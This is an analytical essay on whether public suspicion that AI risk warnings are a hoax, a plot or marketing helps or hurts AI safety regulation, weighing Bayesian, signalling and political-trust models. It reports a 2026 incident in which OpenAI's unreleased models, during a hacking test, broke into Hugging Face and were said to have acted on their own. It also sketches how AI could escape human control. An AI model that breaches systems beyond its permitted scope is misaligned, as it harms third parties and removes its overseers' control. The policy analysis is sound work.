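# How suspicion that AI risk warnings are a hoax or a ploy affects the chances of AI safety regulation

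## What the suspicion is and who voices it

An AI risk claim is a claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The usual argument starts from companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence, a system that rivals people at every kind of mental work. Such a system could do AI research, so it could help build a more capable successor, which could then help build an even more capable one. At some point, people might lose the ability to correct or stop these systems. Other AI risk claims concern people who misuse an obedient system, for instance to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

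Some of those who make these claims are scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Others are departing employees. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The heads of AI companies make these claims too, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

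This last group makes people wonder about motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with older industries. Cigarette companies answered damaging findings by asking for more research, and the nuclear power industry always played down either the chance of an accident or its size. AI executives, by contrast, volunteer that their product might end civilisation, and they keep building it. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds it bizarre that an industry would call its own product essential, inevitable and quite possibly lethal to everyone. A listener who has never heard the argument for AI risk can reasonably ask whether the warnings have a commercial motive.

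The question became front-page political news in September 2026. In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the system had acted on its own, according to ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. On Saturday 12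 September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). On Monday 14 September President Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

### Four accusations

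Some people who distrust AI risk warnings believe that a coordinated group with a hidden aim spreads them in bad faith (the conspiracy frame). Others believe only that companies stress danger to make their products look powerful (the marketing charge). The marketing charge assumes self-interest but no secret plot, so evidence that refutes the conspiracy frame may not refute the marketing charge.

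Trump claims that somebody made up the danger. On 14 September 2026 he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", that "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and blamed Democrats for stoking the panic.

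Trump offered almost no evidence about AI itself. Writers with quite different politics make a better case that the alarm is unfounded. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and no evidence for it, and cites a long run of failed predictions by technology leaders, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the extinction claim wholly unsubstantiated and notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. If these critics are right, the people giving the warnings are mistaken, or at least far too confident, but a warning is a hoax only if the speaker knows it is false. Neither writer goes nearly as far as Trump. Jones thinks rogue AI could pose serious risks to infrastructure, and Bode accepts that the fright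 over automated hacking is "broadly authentic".

The July incident also drew suspicion. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported demands for more transparency and said the FBI declined to comment. But Hugging Face, the victim, reported the break-in days before OpenAI admitted to it, which makes it hard to believe the event was staged.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who spent the first year of Trump's second term as the White House "AI czar" and still advises the president, has a more developed theory. In November 2025 he argued that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), his evidence came mostly from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict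 rules or moratoriums. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity. The largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

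The funding network exists, and nobody involved has hidden it, but the conclusions Sacks draws from it are doubtful. Weiss-Blatt's billion includes money for studying and reducing the risk as well as for talking about it, and some of Open Philanthropy's share pays for technical research at AI companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* notes that trust in AI is higher across developing countries generally, so the gap with China is weak evidence of American propaganda. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The donors talk about other fears, so if they did fund a campaign, it doesn't seem to have passed their concerns on to most of the public.

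When Coxon's post spread, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the threat that freely available AI models pose to the big companies. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The argument alone cannot explain why Coxon's post drew a hundred million views, because Leike's very similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Sharma's in early 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg's explanation, which requires no organiser, is that opinion had turned against data centres in the spring, giving the warning a ready audience. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have described how a belief can then keep spreading because people find it plausible when they hear it repeatedly,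 a process they call an availability cascade. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the reach of Coxon's post is no evidence of whether he was right, and only weak evidence of whether anyone planned the reaction.

A third group of critics looks past the companies to the state. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*, asks whether the alarm is "an excuse for global control". Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, spells out a mechanism. The AI companies face financial ruin and want to become a cartel too big to fail. Democrats will save them, and in return will decide what AI systems tell people about the world. Fear makes the public go along, as Strom believes it did during COVID-19. (Strom does think AI is dangerous, chiefly as a tool of totalitarian information control.)

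The best evidence for this account is in the proposals. Amodei asks for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, for government help with coordination between competitors that would otherwise be "legally challenging", and for talks with authoritarian governments. Each would give states more say over a technology that people use to find things out. Critics who fear that power have read the proposals correctly, but they have not shown that anyone thought of the power before the danger.

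The last accusation comes mostly from the left and takes two forms, which often appear together. One is that the warnings are marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth a trillion dollars have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could wipe out humanity. Coxon had written that the danger "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that such talk can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for self-criticism that doubles as promotion, but the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined it for critics who take the industry's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings.

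The other form of the suspicion is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that is happening now. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) is concerned with data centres and military AI. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the industry itself has imposed. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research group AlgorithmWatch, offers the fullest evidence. Until 2023, he writes, "AI risks" in American and European policy papers meant discrimination and other documented problems, never the collapse of society. That spring, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed open letters about losing control of civilisation and about extinction. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating their words and praising voluntary rules,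 and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. This sequence is consistent with a diversion, but equally consistent with people reacting to ChatGPT, which had appeared a few months before the letters.

### Plots, interests and the word "conspiracy"

Trump's hoax claim and Sacks's "psyop" claim both assume a secret plot. Strom's version of the pretext-for-control charge also assumes one, a bargain between companies and a party, though a milder version would require only politicians who exploit a fear they did not create. The marketing and distraction charges don't require a plot. Kayser-Bril writes that the AI executives may have agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting in 2023, but that more likely each saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

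He mentions a secret meeting because there is a famous precedent. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to research on smoking by calling for more research. Anyone who alleged this in 1954 would have been proposing a conspiracy theory that was true. Philosophers who write about conspiracy theories, including Charles Pigden and M R. X. Dentith, argue that because people do sometimes conspire, calling a belief a conspiracy theory doesn't show that it is false, and each one has to be judged on its evidence. Neither that label nor Trump's use of the word therefore shows whether Amodei and Altman are guilty.

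However, a conspiracy theory is less plausible the more people it has to include. Four executives in a hotel could keep a secret, but a hoax about AI would have to involve rival companies that compete for the same staff and customers, retired scientists, more than a thousand employees who signed a letter, and researchers who quit to denounce their employers.

People with different politics use the same vocabulary. Like Sacks, Stewartson (2026) writes of "psyops" in *AI could kill all humans!*, but Stewartson blames the AI companies, calling them the "Chatbot Industrial Complex". People who distrust the warnings also disagree about policy. Sacks and Trump want fewer rules, Bode thinks the real scandal is that American regulators no longer function, and Kayser-Bril complains that Europe's law came out too weak.

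### Checking the accusations against the record

Company conduct looks worst in lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which the journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter that year, calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Executives at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. If the distraction charge were true, we would expect companies to behave this way, warning about the distant future while resisting rules in the present. Their opposition fits badly with regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules to its own benefit, for example to shut out smaller rivals, because companies that wanted a law for that purpose could have supported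 this one.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, makes a subtler form of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes that Amodei means what he says, but observes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

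Karpf's best example is the plan to seat outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would either be paid by the companies they check or earn a fraction of what the companies' staff earn and soon apply for jobs there. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. This criticism is harder to answer than anything Trump or Sacks has said because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Amodei's essay mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought charges of "hype", "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

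One suspicion is that AI companies warn of danger to attract investment. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and both it and OpenAI have been preparing to go public. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, described chief executives' bleak talk as "part fundraising". Portraying AI as dangerous supports the idea that only a few firms can build it safely, which appeals to investors even if it frightens customers.

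If fear helped sell AI, however, more technology leaders would voice it. Lovely reviewed public statements by the leaders of the world's most valuable technology companies and found that Musk was the only one then in charge who called AI an extinction risk outright. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven, and the value of his company Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, rose by about 700% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Mark Zuckerberg once invited Musk over to ask him to tone down the warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Investors also seem to have seen such talk as bad for business in September 2026, when the prospect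 of a slower build-out pushed technology-related shares down on the Monday after Amodei's essay. The industry's paid advertising also suggests that fear isn't what sells AI, since Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency.

Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". One reader replied that a cynic would behave this way, frightening people while he needed backers for a safety-minded start-up and dropping the subject once he had a product to sell. Lovely partly agreed, at least about Altman. The events of 2026 complicate both readings, because the two men started warning about the risks again just as their companies were preparing to go public, but also just after a real incident.

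Warnings from before the companies existed are more useful for judging sincerity, because the people giving them had no shares in those companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is somewhat weaker evidence, since he was about to start a company whose whole appeal was safety. Musk has said similar things for more than a decade. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates Amodei's work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic was founded. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is a clearer case than Altman. He turned down the big technology companies, has nothing to gain from inflating the danger, and since 2023 has been among the most prominent people warning of extinction.

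Another sign of sincerity is that the speaker has given up something an insincere person would have kept. Resigning counts, though only modestly for someone who had been in the job for four months, and writing an essay doesn't. OpenAI put off the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, which presumably cost it some sales. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue" or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but that is the company's own account. Karpf points to a sacrifice Amodei has not made, writing that he "is not worried enough to delay going public."

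Trump asked the executives when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but his question undermines Sacks's claim of regulatory capture, because greed cannot explain why companies would want rules that would ruin them. Sacks may have a point if the rules would enrich the companies, but then Trump's premise is wrong. Amodei's own text suggests that the companies would not face ruin. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because everyone would slow down together. This is a sensible way to get competitors to accept a costly precaution, but it is also how a cartel works, and which of the two readers see will depend largely on their view of Amodei.

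The accusers also have interests, so the standard that disqualifies Amodei would disqualify them too. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) relays a report that Trump administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, which does not mean that he could. Huang, who agreed with Trump by phone on 14 September that the alarm was excessive, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown.

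Given this record, it is very hard to argue that AI companies invented the danger, because too many people warned of it too early or with nothing to gain. But the record gives a good deal of support to the charge that companies which sincerely believe in the danger also ask for rules that suit them and resist rules that don't.

### What it means for a rule to be feasible

Whether suspicion of either kind hurts the chances of regulation depends on the stage a rule has reached. Feasibility here covers five stages. A rule has public support if most people say they want it. It has political priority if politicians will spend time and favours on it ahead of other business, which is separate from public support. Hinton's warning in 2023 drew enormous attention but led to little discussion on the floor of the US Senate, whereas within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican,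 called the risk "scary as hell".

Enactment is when a rule becomes binding, and Senate Bill 1047 failed at that stage because the governor vetoed it. A proposal can also get through in a weakened form. Earlier in 2026 the White House considered a 90-day government review of the most powerful models before release, but Trump scaled the plan back after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long. Compliance is whether companies do what a rule says. The open letter of March 2023 suggests how they behave when nothing compels them. Several executives signed its call for a pause in developing more powerful models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. Durability is whether a rule survives a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI oversight did not, because Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025 and took more than 16 months to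 issue a fuller order of his own.

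## Theory: what distrust should do to warnings and to demand for rules

Suspicion of AI risk claims could hurt a safety law's chances in two ways. It could make people less worried about the danger, or it could leave them worried but unwilling to let a government deal with it. Economists and political scientists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in cases involving job applicants, business licences or health insurance. Their models suggest that some kinds of distrust should hurt a safety law's chances and others should help.

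### How much a self-interested warning is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and then an AI company warns that it is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, the listener's new belief should depend on how likely the company was to give this warning if the danger is real, and how likely if it isn't.

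Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to the listener, and the company warns in 90 of those 100. If the company profits from alarm, it might also warn in 60% of the 900 safe worlds, which adds 540 false warnings. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are then true, so a warning should raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 14%. A more scrupulous company might warn in only 10% of the safe worlds, giving 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so its warning should raise belief to 50%.

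Self-interest therefore leads to discounting, where a warning moves its audience less because of who gives it, but not to backfire, where the audience moves the opposite way. Even if a company warned equally often whether or not the danger was real, the listener's belief would stay at 10%. Belief falls only if the company is more likely to warn when the danger is absent than when it is real. If it warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it isn't, 60 of every 870 warnings are true, and belief drops to about 7%.

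Someone could reasonably treat an AI company's warnings as evidence against the danger they describe. Cigarette makers played down the danger of a deadly product, so a listener might conclude that a firm with a truly dangerous AI system would keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, and that only a firm with an overrated one would boast about the danger. But this belief is much stronger than the belief that companies are greedy.

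Most listeners won't know which kind of company they are hearing. Suppose a cynical company warns with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, and the listener is 62.5% sure that this company is cynical and otherwise thinks it scrupulous. The overall chance of a false warning is then 0.6, as in the first example, and a warning again raises belief in the danger to 14%. But the listener should also become 89% sure that the company is cynical, because cynical companies warn far more often. If the same company then warned of a separate danger that the listener also thought 10% likely, belief in that danger would rise only to about 11%. A warning can therefore make people slightly more afraid of AI and much more suspicious of the company, even when everyone reasons correctly.

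The number of people giving a warning also matters, and here the conspiracy frame does more damage than the marketing charge. Suppose three people warn, and each is three times as likely to do so if the danger is real. If they made up their minds separately, belief should rise from 10% to 75%. If one organiser put them all up to it, they count as a single warning, and belief should rise only to 25%. Someone who accepts the marketing charge has a reason to discount Altman and Amodei but can still listen to Bengio, who has no company to promote. Someone who thinks the whole campaign is "orchestrated" can discount everybody at once. (Even without a plot, the truth lies somewhere between 25% and 75%, because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other.)

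### Talk that costs nothing and acts that cost something

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when a well-informed speaker wants something slightly different from what the listener wants, the speaker will divide the range of possible facts into a few broad bands and report only which band the truth falls in. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when the two share interests, and talk conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

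Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A company knows the true level and wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because the public would expect it to exaggerate. It can credibly report only whether the danger is below or above 30. The public will take "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65, the middle of each band. A company that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants the public to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. Below 30 it prefers to report "low" and above 30 it prefers "high", so the public can believe either report. If the company wanted the public to overestimate the danger by 25 points or more, no message would carry any information.

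Even an honest company may be able to convey only a vague warning if it has a stake in how people respond. This result also depends on listeners knowing which way the company leans. People who think AI firms want more alarm will interpret a warning differently from people who think the firms want less, to keep regulators away. If firms do want less alarm, a warning goes against their interest and deserves extra weight. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people give such statements more weight.

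A company can also do something expensive. The economist Michael Spence described costly signals like this in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough that only able people think it worth the effort, employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

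The equivalent for an AI company might be to delay a product. Say the delay costs $1 billion. A company that believes in the danger values the extra safety at $2 billion, while a cynical one expects good publicity worth $300 million, so only the believer will delay. If the delay cost $200 million, both would delay, and the public would learn nothing. A sufficiently costly act lowers the chance of a false warning from about 0.6 towards 0.1, which in the earlier example raises belief from 14% to 50%. Anthropic's delay of a training run in late 2026 is an obvious candidate for such an act. However, a costly signal shows only that the speaker believes the warning, and the speaker could still be wrong.

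*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to information that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. Many real statements fall in between. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds that people usually communicate through several channels, and that lying carries a penalty in only some of them. A chief executive can exaggerate freely in an essay, but not in test results that outsiders can rerun. Hugging Face's report of the July break-in was more convincing than anything OpenAI could have written about its models' hacking skills, because Hugging Face had no reason to advertise them.

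### Why distrustful people often want more regulation

Countries with more distrust tend to regulate more, though one might expect people who trust nobody to oppose government regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that those where more people say you "can't be too careful" in dealing with others require more steps to open a business legally. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The pattern disappears among poor countries taken alone, partly because former communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation.

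They explain this with a model in which families raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. Every adult can do routine work, which adds nothing and harms nobody, or start a business, whose output is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uncivic person's business also does harm *e* to everyone else, for instance through pollution, and *e* is greater than 1, so the harm always exceeds the output. Citizens vote on whether starting a business should require official permission.

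The officials come from the same population as everyone else. Civic officials can't tell good applicants from bad, so they refuse them all. Uncivic officials sell permits, and they earn the most by charging a bribe of 1/2. Civic applicants won't pay it, and only the more productive half of the uncivic ones can afford it. If α is the share of civic people, average welfare without regulation is 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*, leaving out a tiny bonus for civic entrepreneurs. With regulation it is ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − *e*).

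If *e* is 1.5 and everyone is civic, welfare is 0.5 without regulation and 0 with it, so regulation is pure waste. If instead nobody is civic, welfare is −1 without regulation and about −0.4 with it. Every official is then corrupt, but the bribes keep out half of the harmful businesses. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." At this value of *e*, regulation raises welfare once more than about 37% of people are uncivic.

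Regulation also increases the distrust that produced it, because where officials sell permits, people benefit from being willing to give and take bribes. A society can therefore end up with either heavy regulation and low trust or light regulation and high trust, and stay that way.

Like the regulation in this model, a law requiring a licence to train the largest AI models would restrict who can enter a business. But everyone in the model agrees that uncivic firms do harm, and they disagree only about what to do. Distrust of AI companies should increase demand for regulation in the same way only if people still believe the technology is dangerous, and the hoax accusation attacks that belief.

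### When distrust of government gets in the way

Hetherington (2004), in *Why Trust Matters*, asked why American policy had moved to the right since the 1960s when the public had not. He argued that people had lost faith in the federal government, which runs most progressive programmes, and so had stopped supporting programmes whose aims they still shared. Trust matters most when a policy asks people to make a sacrifice for somebody else's benefit, and much less when it sends them money. In the mid-1990s, for example, people who could already afford health insurance turned against reform because they feared that a big new bureaucracy would make things worse for them.

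The sacrifice can also be ideological. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph explained that under President George W. Bush, liberals who trusted the government were much more likely than other liberals to support the Iraq war. Conservatives didn't need that trust because they were already inclined to support the war. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* reports that trust likewise increased support for tax cuts only among liberals.

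On Hetherington's argument, distrust of government should have little effect on support for an AI safety law among people who already fear AI and like regulation. It should matter much more for a conservative who dislikes federal agencies, or a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure, because they would have to sacrifice more to support the law. Such distrust may be common. In a 2010 national survey by Hetherington and Rudolph, more than half of Republicans said they "never" trusted the government in Washington.

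But people can distrust "the government" and still trust parts of it. Citrin and Stoker, in a review of research on political trust, define trust as one party trusting another to do a particular thing. Hetherington and Rudolph found that Americans trusted the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Defense far more than "the government in Washington". The effect of trust also depends on what people have in mind when they think of the government. Hetherington and Husser (2012), in *How Trust Matters*, found that the attacks of September 2001 made people think of the government in terms of defence, and that by 2004 trust no longer had its usual effect on their views of race-targeted programmes. If voters came to see AI as a matter of national security, their trust in the armed forces might matter more than their distrust of Washington.

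Experiments on redistribution have not supported Hetherington's theory. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, used material about political corruption to greatly increase people's trust in government, but their support for redistribution hardly changed. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* also reports a negligible effect, both in four British experiments and in a Swiss survey that followed people for 19 years. The Swiss result makes it less likely that the experiments found so little only because a few minutes of extra trust can't undo lifelong habits. Redistribution was one of Hetherington's main cases, so these results suggest that much of the original correlation had some other cause. People who dislike government programmes may simply be readier to say that they distrust the government. Neither study looked at safety rules, where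 the theory might still hold.

### A rule with two kinds of distrust

Aghion's citizens distrust companies more than they distrust officials, while Hetherington's worry mainly about officials. A simple rule accommodates both. It is only an illustration, and few voters do such sums. Suppose a person supports a safety law if

risk × harm × regulator's effectiveness > cost of the law

where risk is the chance that companies will cause the harm if nobody stops them, and effectiveness is the share of that risk the regulator would remove. Set the harm at 100 and the cost at 5.

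| What the person thinks | Risk | Effectiveness | Benefit | Supports the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky and the regulator is fairly good | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| AI is risky but the regulator is poor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | No |
| The regulator is poor and the companies are reckless | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | Yes |
| The danger is a hoax | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

Distrust of companies should increase support for the law, while distrust of regulators should reduce it. The person in the third row trusts nobody and still wants the law.

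However, distrust of companies can raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk. Thinking that AI firms are reckless raises it, thinking that they exaggerate lowers it, and many people think both. In the example of the listener who began with a 10% belief in danger, a fairly good regulator makes the law's benefit 5, which leaves the listener undecided. A discounted warning still helps the law more than silence would. It raises the belief to 14% and the benefit to about 7, so the listener supports the law. The listener would oppose it only if the warning backfired, lowering the belief to 7% and the benefit to about 3.4.

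People who see AI safety as a pretext for control object to the cost of regulation. If they think a regulator would abuse its power, they might put that cost at 15 instead of 5, and then regulation would not be worth it to them even in the first row. Promising them a more capable regulator won't help, because they fear a capable regulator.

The rule gives distrust of companies and distrust of the state equal force, but surveys suggest that distrust of companies matters more. *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2014) scored support for intervention from 0 to 1 among more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries. People with full confidence in major companies scored about 0.09 lower than people with none. People with full confidence in the state scored only 0.02 higher than people with none, a difference that could be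 chance. Contrary to Aghion and colleagues, the paper also found that people who distrust others can want less regulation if they trust the state even less than they trust companies. But Aghion and colleagues' figures show the same imbalance, since people with no confidence in companies wanted the government to take more responsibility, while lack of confidence in civil servants made no clear difference.

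Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...*, extended the test to 113 countries and got the same lopsided result. Czeglédi suggests that people who find companies flawed turn to government without considering its flaws too. The effect of confidence in companies was also larger in countries with a more individualist culture, and the United States ranks very high on individualism.

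If this carries over to AI, American distrust of the companies should increase demand for rules more than distrust of Washington reduces it. But it may not carry over to a particular bill, because the surveys asked about state ownership, competition and government responsibility in general, and nobody was urging respondents to think about the government's failings. Opponents of a real bill will remind voters of those failings, as they did with health reform in the 1990s. Low trust may also divide people. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) found that in 68 democracies, people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention, so a distrustful public may contain more people who want AI banned and more who want no rules.

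### Why populists object to expert warnings

Some people object to rule by experts, whichever company or agency employs them. Cas Mudde's *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) defines populism as the view that society divides into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should carry out the people's general will. Daniele Caramani's *Will vs. Reason* (2017) compares populists with technocrats, who want experts to govern. Both groups think there is a single right answer for society as a whole, which populists look for in the will of the people and technocrats in expertise, and both are impatient with parties that bargain over it.

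AI risk warnings often come from an expert who gives a probability that ordinary people cannot check, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%, and then proposes that other experts decide which models are safe. Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer, in *Science-related populism* (2020), describe people who believe that an academic elite has wrongly taken over decisions about research and the right to say what is true, and that ordinary people's common sense should prevail on both. Someone with these views could reject Hinton's figure and the proposed evaluators without having any opinion about how AI works.

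Still, science-related populism needn't lead to opposition to AI rules. The heads of AI companies are an elite too, and people who trust common sense over expertise may disagree about AI. Some may think that killer machines belong in films, while others may think it obviously foolish to build something cleverer than yourself. Populists in the second group might welcome a plain ban but oppose a commission of specialists.

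### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who give an honest warning may have allies who stand to profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983. The theory takes its name from an example summarised by the Independent Institute, a free-market research group: Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers gained from the same laws because they could sell it illegally. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* goes back as far as the London weavers, who won protection through a Magna Carta provision on cloth. In a passage reprinted in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle explains that firms want shelter from competition and new technology, and that a well-designed rule can provide this shelter while the public thinks the rule serves only the common good.

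Yandle has since applied the idea to AI, in an article listed on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page. The Baptists would be the scientists and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large developers that can afford safety tests their smaller rivals can't. Amodei is both, if Karpf is right about him. The two groups can support the same rule without ever meeting, so a rule that suits Anthropic is weak evidence of a plot. It is also weak evidence that the danger is imaginary, since alcohol ruined lives regardless of how much bootleggers earned. The bootleggers' influence is more likely to show in the details of a rule, such as who pays for the tests and who is exempt.

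Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's 1983 account leaves out voters. They matter to the outlook for AI laws because the alliance works best when the public sees only the Baptists. Once voters look for bootleggers, a company's support can help a bill in the legislature but hurt it with the public. The moral argument may also lose force. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former official's review of the theory, finds that which Baptist arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. A rule based on one such argument may not outlast the administration that accepted it.

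### Predictions to test

If listeners weigh warnings by Bayes' rule, an AI executive's warning should worry them less than the same words from a retired scientist, but more than silence would. If it worries them less than silence would, they either think companies warn most when there is least to fear or are not following Bayes' rule. Acts that require a sacrifice should persuade people more than essays do. People who think the warnings are a conspiracy should discount independent scientists almost as heavily as executives, while people who think they are only company marketing should discount the scientists less.

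Distrust of AI companies should increase demand for rules, unless it has convinced people that the danger is invented. Distrust of the government should reduce that demand, especially among people who would have to give something up under the law. If the international surveys are a good guide, distrust of companies will have the larger effect. Support for a law should rise if a trusted agency enforces it, and fall among suspicious voters if an AI company endorses it. Science-related populism should predict disbelief in experts' warnings better than it predicts opposition to limits on AI companies.

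Polls and votes could also show which kind of distrust does more to reduce the chances of regulation. If the hoax accusation mainly makes people doubt the danger, general support for AI rules should fall as the accusation spreads. If it mainly makes them doubt the regulators, people should keep telling pollsters they want AI regulated but turn against particular bills.

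## Opinion surveys on trust, fear and support for rules

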